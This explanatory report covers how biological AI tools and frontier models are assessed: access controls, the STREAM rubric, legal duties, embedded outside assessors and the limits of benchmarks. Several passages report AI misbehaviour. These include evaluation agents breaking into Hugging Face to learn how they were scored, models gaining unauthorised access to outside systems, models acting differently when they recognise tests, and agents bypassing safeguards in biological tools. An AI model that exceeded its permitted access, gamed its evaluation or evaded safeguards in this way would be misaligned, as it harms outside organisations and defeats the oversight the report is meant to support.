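| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
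| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data confirming its results | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A developer who hosts a tool above level 1 can use the checks for one level lower. The developer checks an affiliation and an email address or phone number to confirm that users are identifiable and legitimate. Someone might also speak to users by video, look at official identification and check that they belong to the scientific community, to confirm that they have a reason to use the tool. For a specific project, the developer could ask for funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid users who receive the full model from sharing it.

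These checks would do more to deter an outsider with no scientific connections than a malicious scientist with a real post and grant. They can also exclude honest people. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer ones, particularly those in the Global South. One expert they interviewed wanted a person, not an automated system, to make these judgements.

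An academic developer would have to pay for hosting, legal advice on licences and staff to check users. If 400 people a year ask for a level 3 tool and each check takes 45 minutes, the checks take 300 hours a year. That is about eight weeks of full-time work for a group that may be a professor and three students. The work continues for as long as the tool is available, even after the student who set it up has left. Restricting access can also make research harder to publish, because most journals and many funders expect open data and tools.

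Large organisations can absorb these costs more easily. Staff at US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures they would need. The framework's best proposals for smaller groups are free or cheap hosting, provided by funders, and shared platforms that check users for many developers. Without that help, a group might publish the weights because that is the cheapest option.

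### From rating to decision

StrainCast is an invented tool that predicts how well vaccines will work against future variants. The vaccine institute that built it could use its rubric to decide whether to release, restrict or delay the tool. Before the experts score the tool, the institute writes down four rules.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| Capability is 0 or 1 | Release: a hosted service open to anyone |
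| Capability is 2 and the filter passes its test | Restricted access: a hosted service for verified users |
| Capability is 2 and the filter fails its test | Release after repair: no outside access until the filter passes a new test |
| Capability is 3 | No release: only the institute's staff may use StrainCast |

The filter is meant to reject requests about any virus except the common one StrainCast was built for. To pass, it must block all 300 test requests about other viruses, which would show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such requests. The institute had to choose the 1% limit itself. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, even for the leading AI companies.

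As before, the experts give StrainCast a 2 for capability. They then try to rule out a 3 by picking five tasks that no existing tool can do and spending two weeks adapting StrainCast to them. It does no better than guesswork on any of them. Five tasks can't completely rule out a 3, but this is much better evidence than a statement that nobody has noticed such an ability.

The filter misses 12 of the 300 requests, so the third rule applies and the institute postpones the release. Its engineers repair the filter. The testers then test it with 300 new requests, because the engineers have seen the old ones, and it blocks all of them. The institute opens StrainCast to verified users six weeks late.

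If a rival tool had lowered the capability score to 1, the institute could have opened the service to anyone. If StrainCast had succeeded at even one of the five tasks, it would have scored 3 and stayed inside the institute. Vaccine makers could still have benefited by sending in questions for the staff to run. The institute should also set a date to review any refusal, since better defences elsewhere might make a limited release safe.

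If the institute's director has a good reason to depart from the rules, such as an outbreak that makes the tool urgently useful, they should explain in writing why the benefit justifies the risk. Anthropic's policy requires a similar explanation in its regular risk reports. It also requires approval from the board and a separate trust if the company goes ahead largely because rival models pose similar risks.

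### What the law requires

Much of this remains voluntary. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, and its duties for general-purpose models came into force on 2 August 2025 (CMS, *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?*, 2025). Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce biological risks. They can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply, but it states that doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

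GovAI finds that the requirements give providers much discretion in evaluating and reporting biological risks. Companies use different methods and baselines, so the EU's AI Office can't easily compare their results, and it knows little about how they respond to worrying ones. GovAI recommends that providers report uplift in a standard format and name a response for each capability threshold. A regulator could then check whether a company had done what it promised.

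In the United States, the closest equivalents are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting limit, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. Companies still choose which test results would mean that a model had reached this threshold of harm.

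The federal approach is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Conner's article on the framework explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the government had the power to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month, so a company might hesitate to refuse access. In October, President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring and independent assessments. Panjabi points out that the accord is also voluntary and largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

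Developers of biological tools mostly fall outside these rules, although Europe's unclear wording may cover the largest tools. The European Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model partly by the computing power used to train it and whether it generates language. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law for now* argues that the largest version of the protein model ESM3 meets both criteria if protein sequences count as a language. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) agree that the EU AI Act is ambiguous and think it desirable for ESM3's provider to have the same duties to assess and reduce risk.

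Even if the AI Office accepted these arguments, most biological tools would still fall outside the rules. The Act's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ training operations, more than 3,000 times what AlphaFold 2 took. New York's revenue threshold excludes almost every university laboratory. If the institute had ignored its red rating and published StrainCast's weights, it would probably have broken none of these rules.

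## Who checks the assessment, and how much time do they have?

The law mostly lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so outsiders depend on the model report to judge how good an assessment was. Reports differ so much in what they include that even specialists can struggle to tell a careful test from a careless one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a rubric for grading the reports.

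### A rubric for model reports

STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question from the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on during the test |
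| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the scores are |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | How long staff had to weigh the results before release |

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller standard. For a human baseline, the minimum is to report how many people took the test and their qualifications, and the fuller standard is to also report how the testers recruited them. A report scores 0 if it falls short of the minimum, 0.5 if it meets the minimum, and 1 if it also meets all or most of the fuller standard.

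Suppose a report describes several tests that together make all 28 criteria relevant. If it meets 12 criteria, partly meets 8 and misses 8, it scores 12 + (8 × 0.5) = 16 out of 28, or 57%. Fewer criteria usually apply to a single test, because some are alternatives. For example, if experts mark the answers and the test has a human baseline, 23 criteria apply, because the three about automatic grading and the two for tests without a human baseline don't.

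McCaslin and colleagues hold that a report gives outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. The invented report falls far short of this, and even one that scored 27 would fail. That seems too strict, because some criteria matter more than others. An expert can still check the tests if a report doesn't forecast how the model might improve over the next few months, but if it doesn't describe the elicitation, nobody can tell whether a low test score came from a weak model or from poor elicitation. Two reports with 16 points can therefore differ greatly in value, depending on which criteria each one misses.

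STREAM grades how well developers report their tests, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could earn full marks for describing a test of ten easy questions and admitting that they prove little, but score close to zero if it ran excellent tests and published only two sentences about them. STREAM also doesn't cover probing by experts or controlled trials of uplift, so a model report could score well with little information about the most realistic tests.

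Some details of a biological test would help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer omit them without losing points if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. This is a sensible compromise for biology. It also creates work for outside assessors, and four of STREAM's eight authors were at METR or SecureBio, which assess AI models.

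### How real reports have scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. They chose companies that already published more than most. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table shows the test with the best result.

| Model | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
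| OpenAI's o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory biology | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology, and a proxy for weapons knowledge | 5 of 19 on each |

These counts give partly and fully met criteria equal weight, so the scores in points would be lower unless every criterion counted was fully met. Even a report that combined the best practice from all three would have fully met 8 of the 23 criteria considered and partly met another 8. It would score 12 out of 23, or 52%, which is lower than the score of the invented report above.

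The missing details could change how readers understand the results. OpenAI used an easier multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio gave the two models the harder, exact-match version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that an easier test might hide progress.

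Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. A reader would probably worry more about a model that rivals experts than about one that is somewhat better than the previous Gemini model.

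None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a release decision, because readers can't tell whether the company moved its threshold after seeing the score.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently. They reduced this problem by having two people grade most tests separately and by asking the companies to comment. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the grades don't measure how well companies follow it. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so today's reports may do better.

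### What makes an assessor independent

Readers of even a perfect model report have to trust that the developer ran the tests as described. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and to Merck, which in their account deliberately obscured worrying data about Vioxx. An outside assessor can look at the evidence behind the report. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

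The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can confirm a developer's claims, test them again by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Such expertise would help most university groups that build biological tools, since few have a biosecurity specialist.

An assessor adds little if the developer chooses the tests, pays only for favorable findings and can suppress the report. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant to prevent this. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies AEF-1 to its own work.

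SecureBio asks for access to a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, and to versions without filters or safety training. It needed several versions to find that an early GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing one kind of hazardous request. If SecureBio believes it had too little access to judge something, it says so in its public report. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't explain what that means in practice, so assessors still have to negotiate.

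SecureBio sometimes charges companies for the cost of an assessment, but never accepts money that depends on the result. It discloses whether it received funding and gives developers no control over its research. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors still have an incentive to please companies, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an assessor that loses one of them loses a large part of its work. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning assessors to companies and paying the assessors from a common fund.

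SecureBio also decides which methods to use and how to interpret the results. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. If a model got 80% on the shared tasks and 55% on equally hard private ones, SecureBio would suspect that the model had already seen some of the shared tasks. Developers get overall scores instead of answers, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass.

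Before SecureBio publishes a report, the developer can mark confidential business information for removal, but it can't remove a result because it is embarrassing. SecureBio also withholds anything that could help someone cause harm. It states whether the redactions affect its conclusions, so readers at least know when important evidence is missing. This is SecureBio's own account, though, and readers have few ways to check it.

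### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its models, and outsiders have begun to review these reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of the August 2026 report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, was low.

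METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Readers of the public report couldn't have known this, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the private one.

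Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, even though it was critical, so there is little reason to think that the veto softened METR's verdict. Such a veto could still mislead readers if a company allowed only favourable reviews. The review was also late. It came out on 20 October, whereas the risk report described the position on 15 July.

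On 5 November, METR published two further assessments, based on much deeper access, of AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters to outside readers of a risk rating because crossing a warning threshold is a reason to prepare even when the present risk is low.

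For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers that the redactions were important, but readers can't check the reasoning.

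Better access to a company's private evidence may make an assessment more accurate but harder to verify. Biological assessments face the same problem, since the most informative evidence may be the most dangerous to publish. A second assessor, chosen by someone other than the company, could help by reviewing the same evidence and publishing only whether it agrees with the first assessment.

### Assessors who work inside the companies

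Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people or competitors. Instead, it gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

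METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, and METR can publicly question whether a redaction was justified. These terms are considerably better than those of the October review. Anthropic compared the assessors to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is slightly generous, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR.

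OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists the four organisations taking part: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models undermine the measures meant to control them or their successors, during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

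Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise. He thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the weaker commitments in the White House accord that OpenAI signed.

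Assessors with a narrow scope may miss problems they weren't looking for. A team with six weeks to study tests for deception is unlikely to notice that a biology filter is off. None of OpenAI's four organisations specialises in biosecurity, and SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that the company supplied. If the embedded pilots go well, OpenAI should add a biosecurity assessor who can see how the company applies its safeguards.

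### How long assessors and staff have

A developer can give assessors excellent access but too little time. STREAM gives half a point for a general statement of how long the responsible staff had to consider the results before release, and a full point for a rough figure. McCaslin and colleagues consider a few hours or days a sign of haste, and cite press reports from 2024 and 2025 that this had happened. Reed and colleagues cite a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing.

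The periods disclosed in 2026 look longer, but they cover different activities.

| Date | Activity | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | Considering results before some releases, according to press reports | A few hours or days |
| February to March 2026 | METR's assessment of AI agents inside four companies | 4 weeks |
| October to November 2026 | SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, from access to final report | 18 days |
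| November 2026 | AISI's cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 days |
| November 2026 | From SecureBio's final report to the model's release | 4 days |

The last row comes closest to the measure in STREAM. SecureBio delivered its final report on a Friday and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday, so OpenAI's staff had days to consider the finished assessment, much as in the earlier press reports. But they had known SecureBio's first findings for 18 days and had already fixed the most serious fault. A developer that gets results throughout testing needs less time at the end than one that gets them all at once.

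SecureBio had the revised versions for only a week before its final report. A week was long enough to repeat the benchmarks but less suitable for testing whether the repaired model still failed on unfamiliar requests, which assessors first have to write and check for realism.

A short window also limits which tests are possible. An eight-week laboratory trial with novices wouldn't fit even within the 30 days the US framework allows. A developer could instead run slow trials on the previous model and use benchmarks to check whether the new one is much better. This works if the gap between the models is small. After several small improvements, the developer would need a new trial, because nobody would know how the latest model compared with the one in the old trial.

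How much time assessors should have depends on how the developer plans to release the model. Developers of open-weight models can do little about a problem found after release, so they should give assessors more time, even though many have less money to pay for the extra work. STREAM also recommends that these developers predict how users might improve the model over the next 12 to 24 months, instead of the next 3 to 6.

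### Harm before the public release

Even a long review period may start too late, because employees and AI agents use a new model inside the company before the public does, and some models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased system, "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. In January 2025, METR argued that models can be dangerous before their public release. An employee might misuse a model, a thief might copy its weights, or the model itself might act without authorisation.

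In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation rather than stealing the answers.

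Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development. That is correct, but more testing alone would not have solved it either, because the break-in happened during a test. A company that runs extra tests on poorly isolated computers creates more chances for another break-in.

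Outside assessors have had similar trouble. In August, the UK's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a cyber test. This happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

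Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. One evaluation partner had built all the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

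The fourth case slightly supports outside assessment, because preparing evidence for somebody else led Anthropic to find a mistake that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It is also a warning to people who test biological capabilities. Like the cyber testers, they often need model versions without safeguards, and they should confirm that the test environment is isolated before they switch the model on.

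These incidents complicate the idea that internal use is the easiest form of release to reverse. A company can switch off its own agents at any time, but it can't undo a break-in. In the worked example about withdrawing a tool, assessing a hosted model first gained 28 units of avoided harm and cost 54.8, because withdrawal would avert 90% of the harm. If agents did most of their damage before anyone intervened, and switching them off averted only 20%, the gain would be:

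0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 84

Assessing the agents before using them would then be worth the cost, even though the company could stop them whenever it liked.

### The case for assessing models earlier

Apollo Research gives two further reasons not to rely on a test just before release. Many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also detect that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it does elsewhere. Assessors who can watch ordinary internal use are more likely to notice the difference.

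The first reason applies directly to biology. Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months in exchanges with contractors. Tests of the public version could have shown that the filters worked without revealing that some users didn't have them. An assessor who checked the whole company every three months would have had several chances to find the gap.

METR tried this broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of concentrating on one new model. METR concludes in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that regular assessments of a company look much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. The evidence so far comes from a pilot, and METR has an interest in the approach succeeding, but the argument fits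 the incidents of 2026 well.

Assessment during training has a separate advantage for biology. If early tests show that the model is unexpectedly skilled with viruses, the developer can still change the training data. Once training is over, the developer has to rely on refusals and filters.

### What earlier assessment costs

Results from early assessments go out of date because the model keeps changing. SecureBio's first finding about GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals no longer held after OpenAI updated the model. An assessment during training can therefore supplement a test of the final version but can't replace it.

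Assessing every internal version in full would also be impractical. A company that produces a new version every two weeks would have 26 to assess each year. If each full assessment took 18 days, one team would need 468 days to assess them all. If the team instead spent one day checking each version and fully assessed only the five with the largest changes, it would need 26 + (5 × 18) = 116 days. However, the quick check might miss a new capability that none of its questions cover.

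Each assessor with deep access could leak a company's secrets or even help someone steal a model. OpenAI addresses this risk by having assessors work in a secure environment on its premises. This protects the model but gives the company more control over how assessors work.

Assessors who share an office with a company's staff may grow reluctant to criticise them, or may start hoping for a job there. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between assessing a company and working for it. Rotating assessors would also help, though newcomers would need time to learn how the company works.

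Few of these burdens are justified for a typical biological tool. StrainCast, for example, can't break into another organisation's computers. The vaccine institute could let its own staff use it after a short check that outsiders can't reach the tool or copy its weights. If the institute later connected StrainCast to an AI agent or an automated laboratory, it should assess the whole system before its staff used it, because the combination could act without a scientist approving each step.

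## What can a pre-release assessment miss?

Even an assessor with full access and plenty of time learns only how a model performs on tests, and has to infer how much harm people might do with it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is large because an attacker needs much more than the knowledge that most tests measure.

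### From a test score to an attack

To cause serious harm with a biological weapon, someone has to know what to do, succeed at the laboratory work, obtain the materials and want to do it. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* compares evaluations of AI models to in vitro studies, which test a drug on cells in a dish before anyone gives it to patients. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while an uplift trial large enough to produce a clear result costs millions, so most of the evidence on AI comes from testing models rather than from trials with people.

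In one of the two trials published in February 2026, AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based problems, while in the other it didn't significantly increase the number who completed a set of hands-on laboratory tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls these trials the most rigorous attempts yet to study the risk empirically. The trials used different people and tasks, so the difference between their results isn't a precise measure of how much laboratory skill matters.

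Automation could make manual skill less important. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model. An attacker would still need access to the robot and the materials, and no set of questions can show whether a company that sells DNA would fill the attacker's order.

A simple calculation shows how a test score can mislead. The figures are invented.

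| What an attacker needs | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A workable plan | 20% | 80% |
| Success in the laboratory | 5% | 5% |
| The materials | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.4% |

AI seems to make success four times as likely. But this assumes that the people who need AI to write a plan are as good in the laboratory as the people who don't, which is unlikely. If only 1% of the people who need AI would succeed in the laboratory, AI raises the overall chance of success from 0.1% to 0.16%, an increase of 60% instead of 300%.

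Motive is the hardest part to assess, even when a company can watch real users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of researchers who used Claude for advanced biology that could also have helped develop weapons, and Anthropic banned their accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, because similar work can lead to vaccines, so it erred on the side of caution (The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Anthropic called these people "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended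 harm.

Before release there are no users to watch, so assessors have to assume how many people would attempt an attack. A better tool could raise that number, because someone who had given up on an attack as too difficult might reconsider.

### The dispute over the size of the risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology. In an early classroom study, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that AI would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group that used only the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, included such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from AI.

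Peppin and colleagues were also sceptical about biological tools. Even the best tools had trouble with core tasks, and the data needed to improve them was scarce and expensive. Using a tool's designs took skill, equipment and materials, and by some estimates only 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and access to materials. Still, a tool that improved the designs available to 30,000 capable people could matter a great deal. Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had misused a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm. They concluded that the danger lay in the future, but said it would be irresponsible to dismiss it.

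The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by looking at three design tasks. The committee found that existing tools could design toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local. Tools might be able to model a few features related to disease severity, but there was too little data to do this well. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could be used to train one to do so. AI also did not necessarily make it easier to physically produce a design.

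Others thought the danger was much closer. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites assessments that chatbots were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. According to an analysis summarised in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people overstate how much laboratory skill is impossible to write down, and current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known dangerous virus. However, a model giving accurate guidance is weaker evidence of danger than a novice succeeding with that guidance.

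Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts that burden on people who say AI is dangerous. But a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, so it is reasonable to ask the developer for evidence of safety before release. Sagan's standard is better suited to deciding whether to pass a costly law that covers every model.

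### Which sceptical claims still stand

Researchers have since used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In laboratory tests, 16 of the phages worked, and their genomes differed substantially from known ones. The National Academies' statement that no tool can design a virus is therefore out of date, at least if phages count. The researchers started from a small, known phage, so one could object that they didn't design the viruses from scratch. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites later work showing that Evo 2's working phages stayed close to known sequences in evolutionary terms.

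Phages don't infect people. A dangerous human virus would have to reproduce in human cells, spread between people and escape the immune system, and each of these is a further design problem. The same review found no published study in which a laboratory had confirmed that a new, AI-designed human pathogen worked. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, update the National Academies' analysis and agree that Evo 2's progress does not by itself mean models can now design dangerous new pathogens. But they report that AI agents and automated laboratories have gone from largely future concerns to early demonstrations.

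General-purpose models have changed faster. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. They found that many tasks had become uninformative, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that experts think matter for real-world risk. This suggests that newer models have improved at more than trivia.

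| Sceptical claim | Later evidence | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots give no measurable help beyond the internet | Novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks | No, for work on a computer |
| Laboratory skill holds novices back | AI brought no significant gain in the 153-person trial | Yes for models from mid-2025, but uncertain for current ones |
| No tool can design a virus | AI-designed phages worked in the laboratory | Only for viruses that infect people |
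| Making and testing a design is a bottleneck | Automated laboratories can do some tasks | Mostly |

The sceptics were right that a high score on a knowledge test doesn't amount to a weapon. Their conclusion that the risk was not immediate rested partly on tests of models that are now more than two years old, so developers shouldn't use it to justify releasing a current model.

### Errors that make a system look safer than it is

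Testers can underestimate a model by using it badly. A model becomes more capable when software lets it plan, call other programs and act on the results. For example, junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments with CRISPR-GPT, which combines a language model with such software. Testing the language model alone would have missed some of what the system could do.

Testers can check for weak elicitation by repeatedly doubling their effort and seeing whether the score levels off. If a model scores 40%, 52%, 58% and then 59%, it is probably near the highest score that method can produce. If it scores 40%, 50%, 60% and then 70%, testers should treat 70% as a minimum and keep increasing the effort.

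Even a well-run test can give a result that is out of date within months, because users find ways to get more out of the model. A developer can allow for this by adding a margin to the score. If earlier models typically gained 10 points in the six months after release, a new model that scores 55 should have the safeguards intended for one that scores 65.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise some tasks as evaluations and act differently than they would on similar tasks in ordinary use. A model that recognises a biology test might refuse more harmful requests than usual, making its safeguards look better than they are. It might also do worse on a dangerous task, making it look less capable than it is.

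Testers can compare how often a model refuses obvious test questions and harmful requests that look like ordinary research. Suppose it refuses 95 of 100 obvious requests but only 70 of 100 realistic ones. The gap could mean that the model detected the test, but it could also arise because realistic requests are harder to recognise as harmful. Either way, the developer should rely on the 70% refusal rate, because it is closer to what an attacker would encounter.

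How often a model refuses requests can be a poor guide to how dangerous its outputs are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites SPIKE-Bench, a test in which language models' refusal rates poorly predicted how risky their protein sequences were. A developer whose model writes sequences should therefore count refusals and also have experts assess the sequences.

An assessment can also miss a risk if the people who represent attackers in its trials have the wrong skills or resources. A trial with novices doesn't show what a trained biologist could gain. A well-equipped group may improve by a smaller percentage than a beginner, but the improvement could matter more because the group can act on it. Employees of a legitimate laboratory are a particular problem because they may already have access to its equipment and materials, and would pass most identity checks.

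### Tools that are harmless alone

Assessors usually examine one system at a time, but an attacker can use several together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) discusses this problem. A biological tool might seem low-risk because few people can operate it, and an AI agent might seem low-risk because it can't design proteins well. If the agent can operate the tool, neither assessment describes what a user can do with both.

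The Forum expects agents to help less skilled people by choosing the right tool, preparing its inputs and explaining its results. Agents could also help experts create worse threats by combining several tools and repeatedly improving a design. They might also rebuild a restricted tool or restore abilities that its developer removed.

The Forum cites experiments suggesting that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside a biological tool. For riskier work, it recommends controls across the whole system, such as extra authorisation, activity logs and human review.

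An assessment can also miss risks that arise from a series of steps that each look harmless. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that the riskiest future systems may simply connect ordinary tasks, such as searching, designing, simulating and troubleshooting. A reviewer who checks each request separately could approve all of them without recognizing their combined purpose.

Assessors can't test every combination of tools and agents. Twenty tools alone make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Assessors need to choose the combinations most likely to matter, for example by pairing each new agent with the most capable public tool in each category.

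A pre-release assessment can also miss risks that arise when a system is combined with one released later. Suppose a university assesses and releases a protein tool in March, and an AI company releases an agent in June that can run it. The university couldn't have tested the combination in March, so the AI company should test it in June. If it doesn't, nobody will have assessed the combination available to users, even if both developers assessed their own systems.

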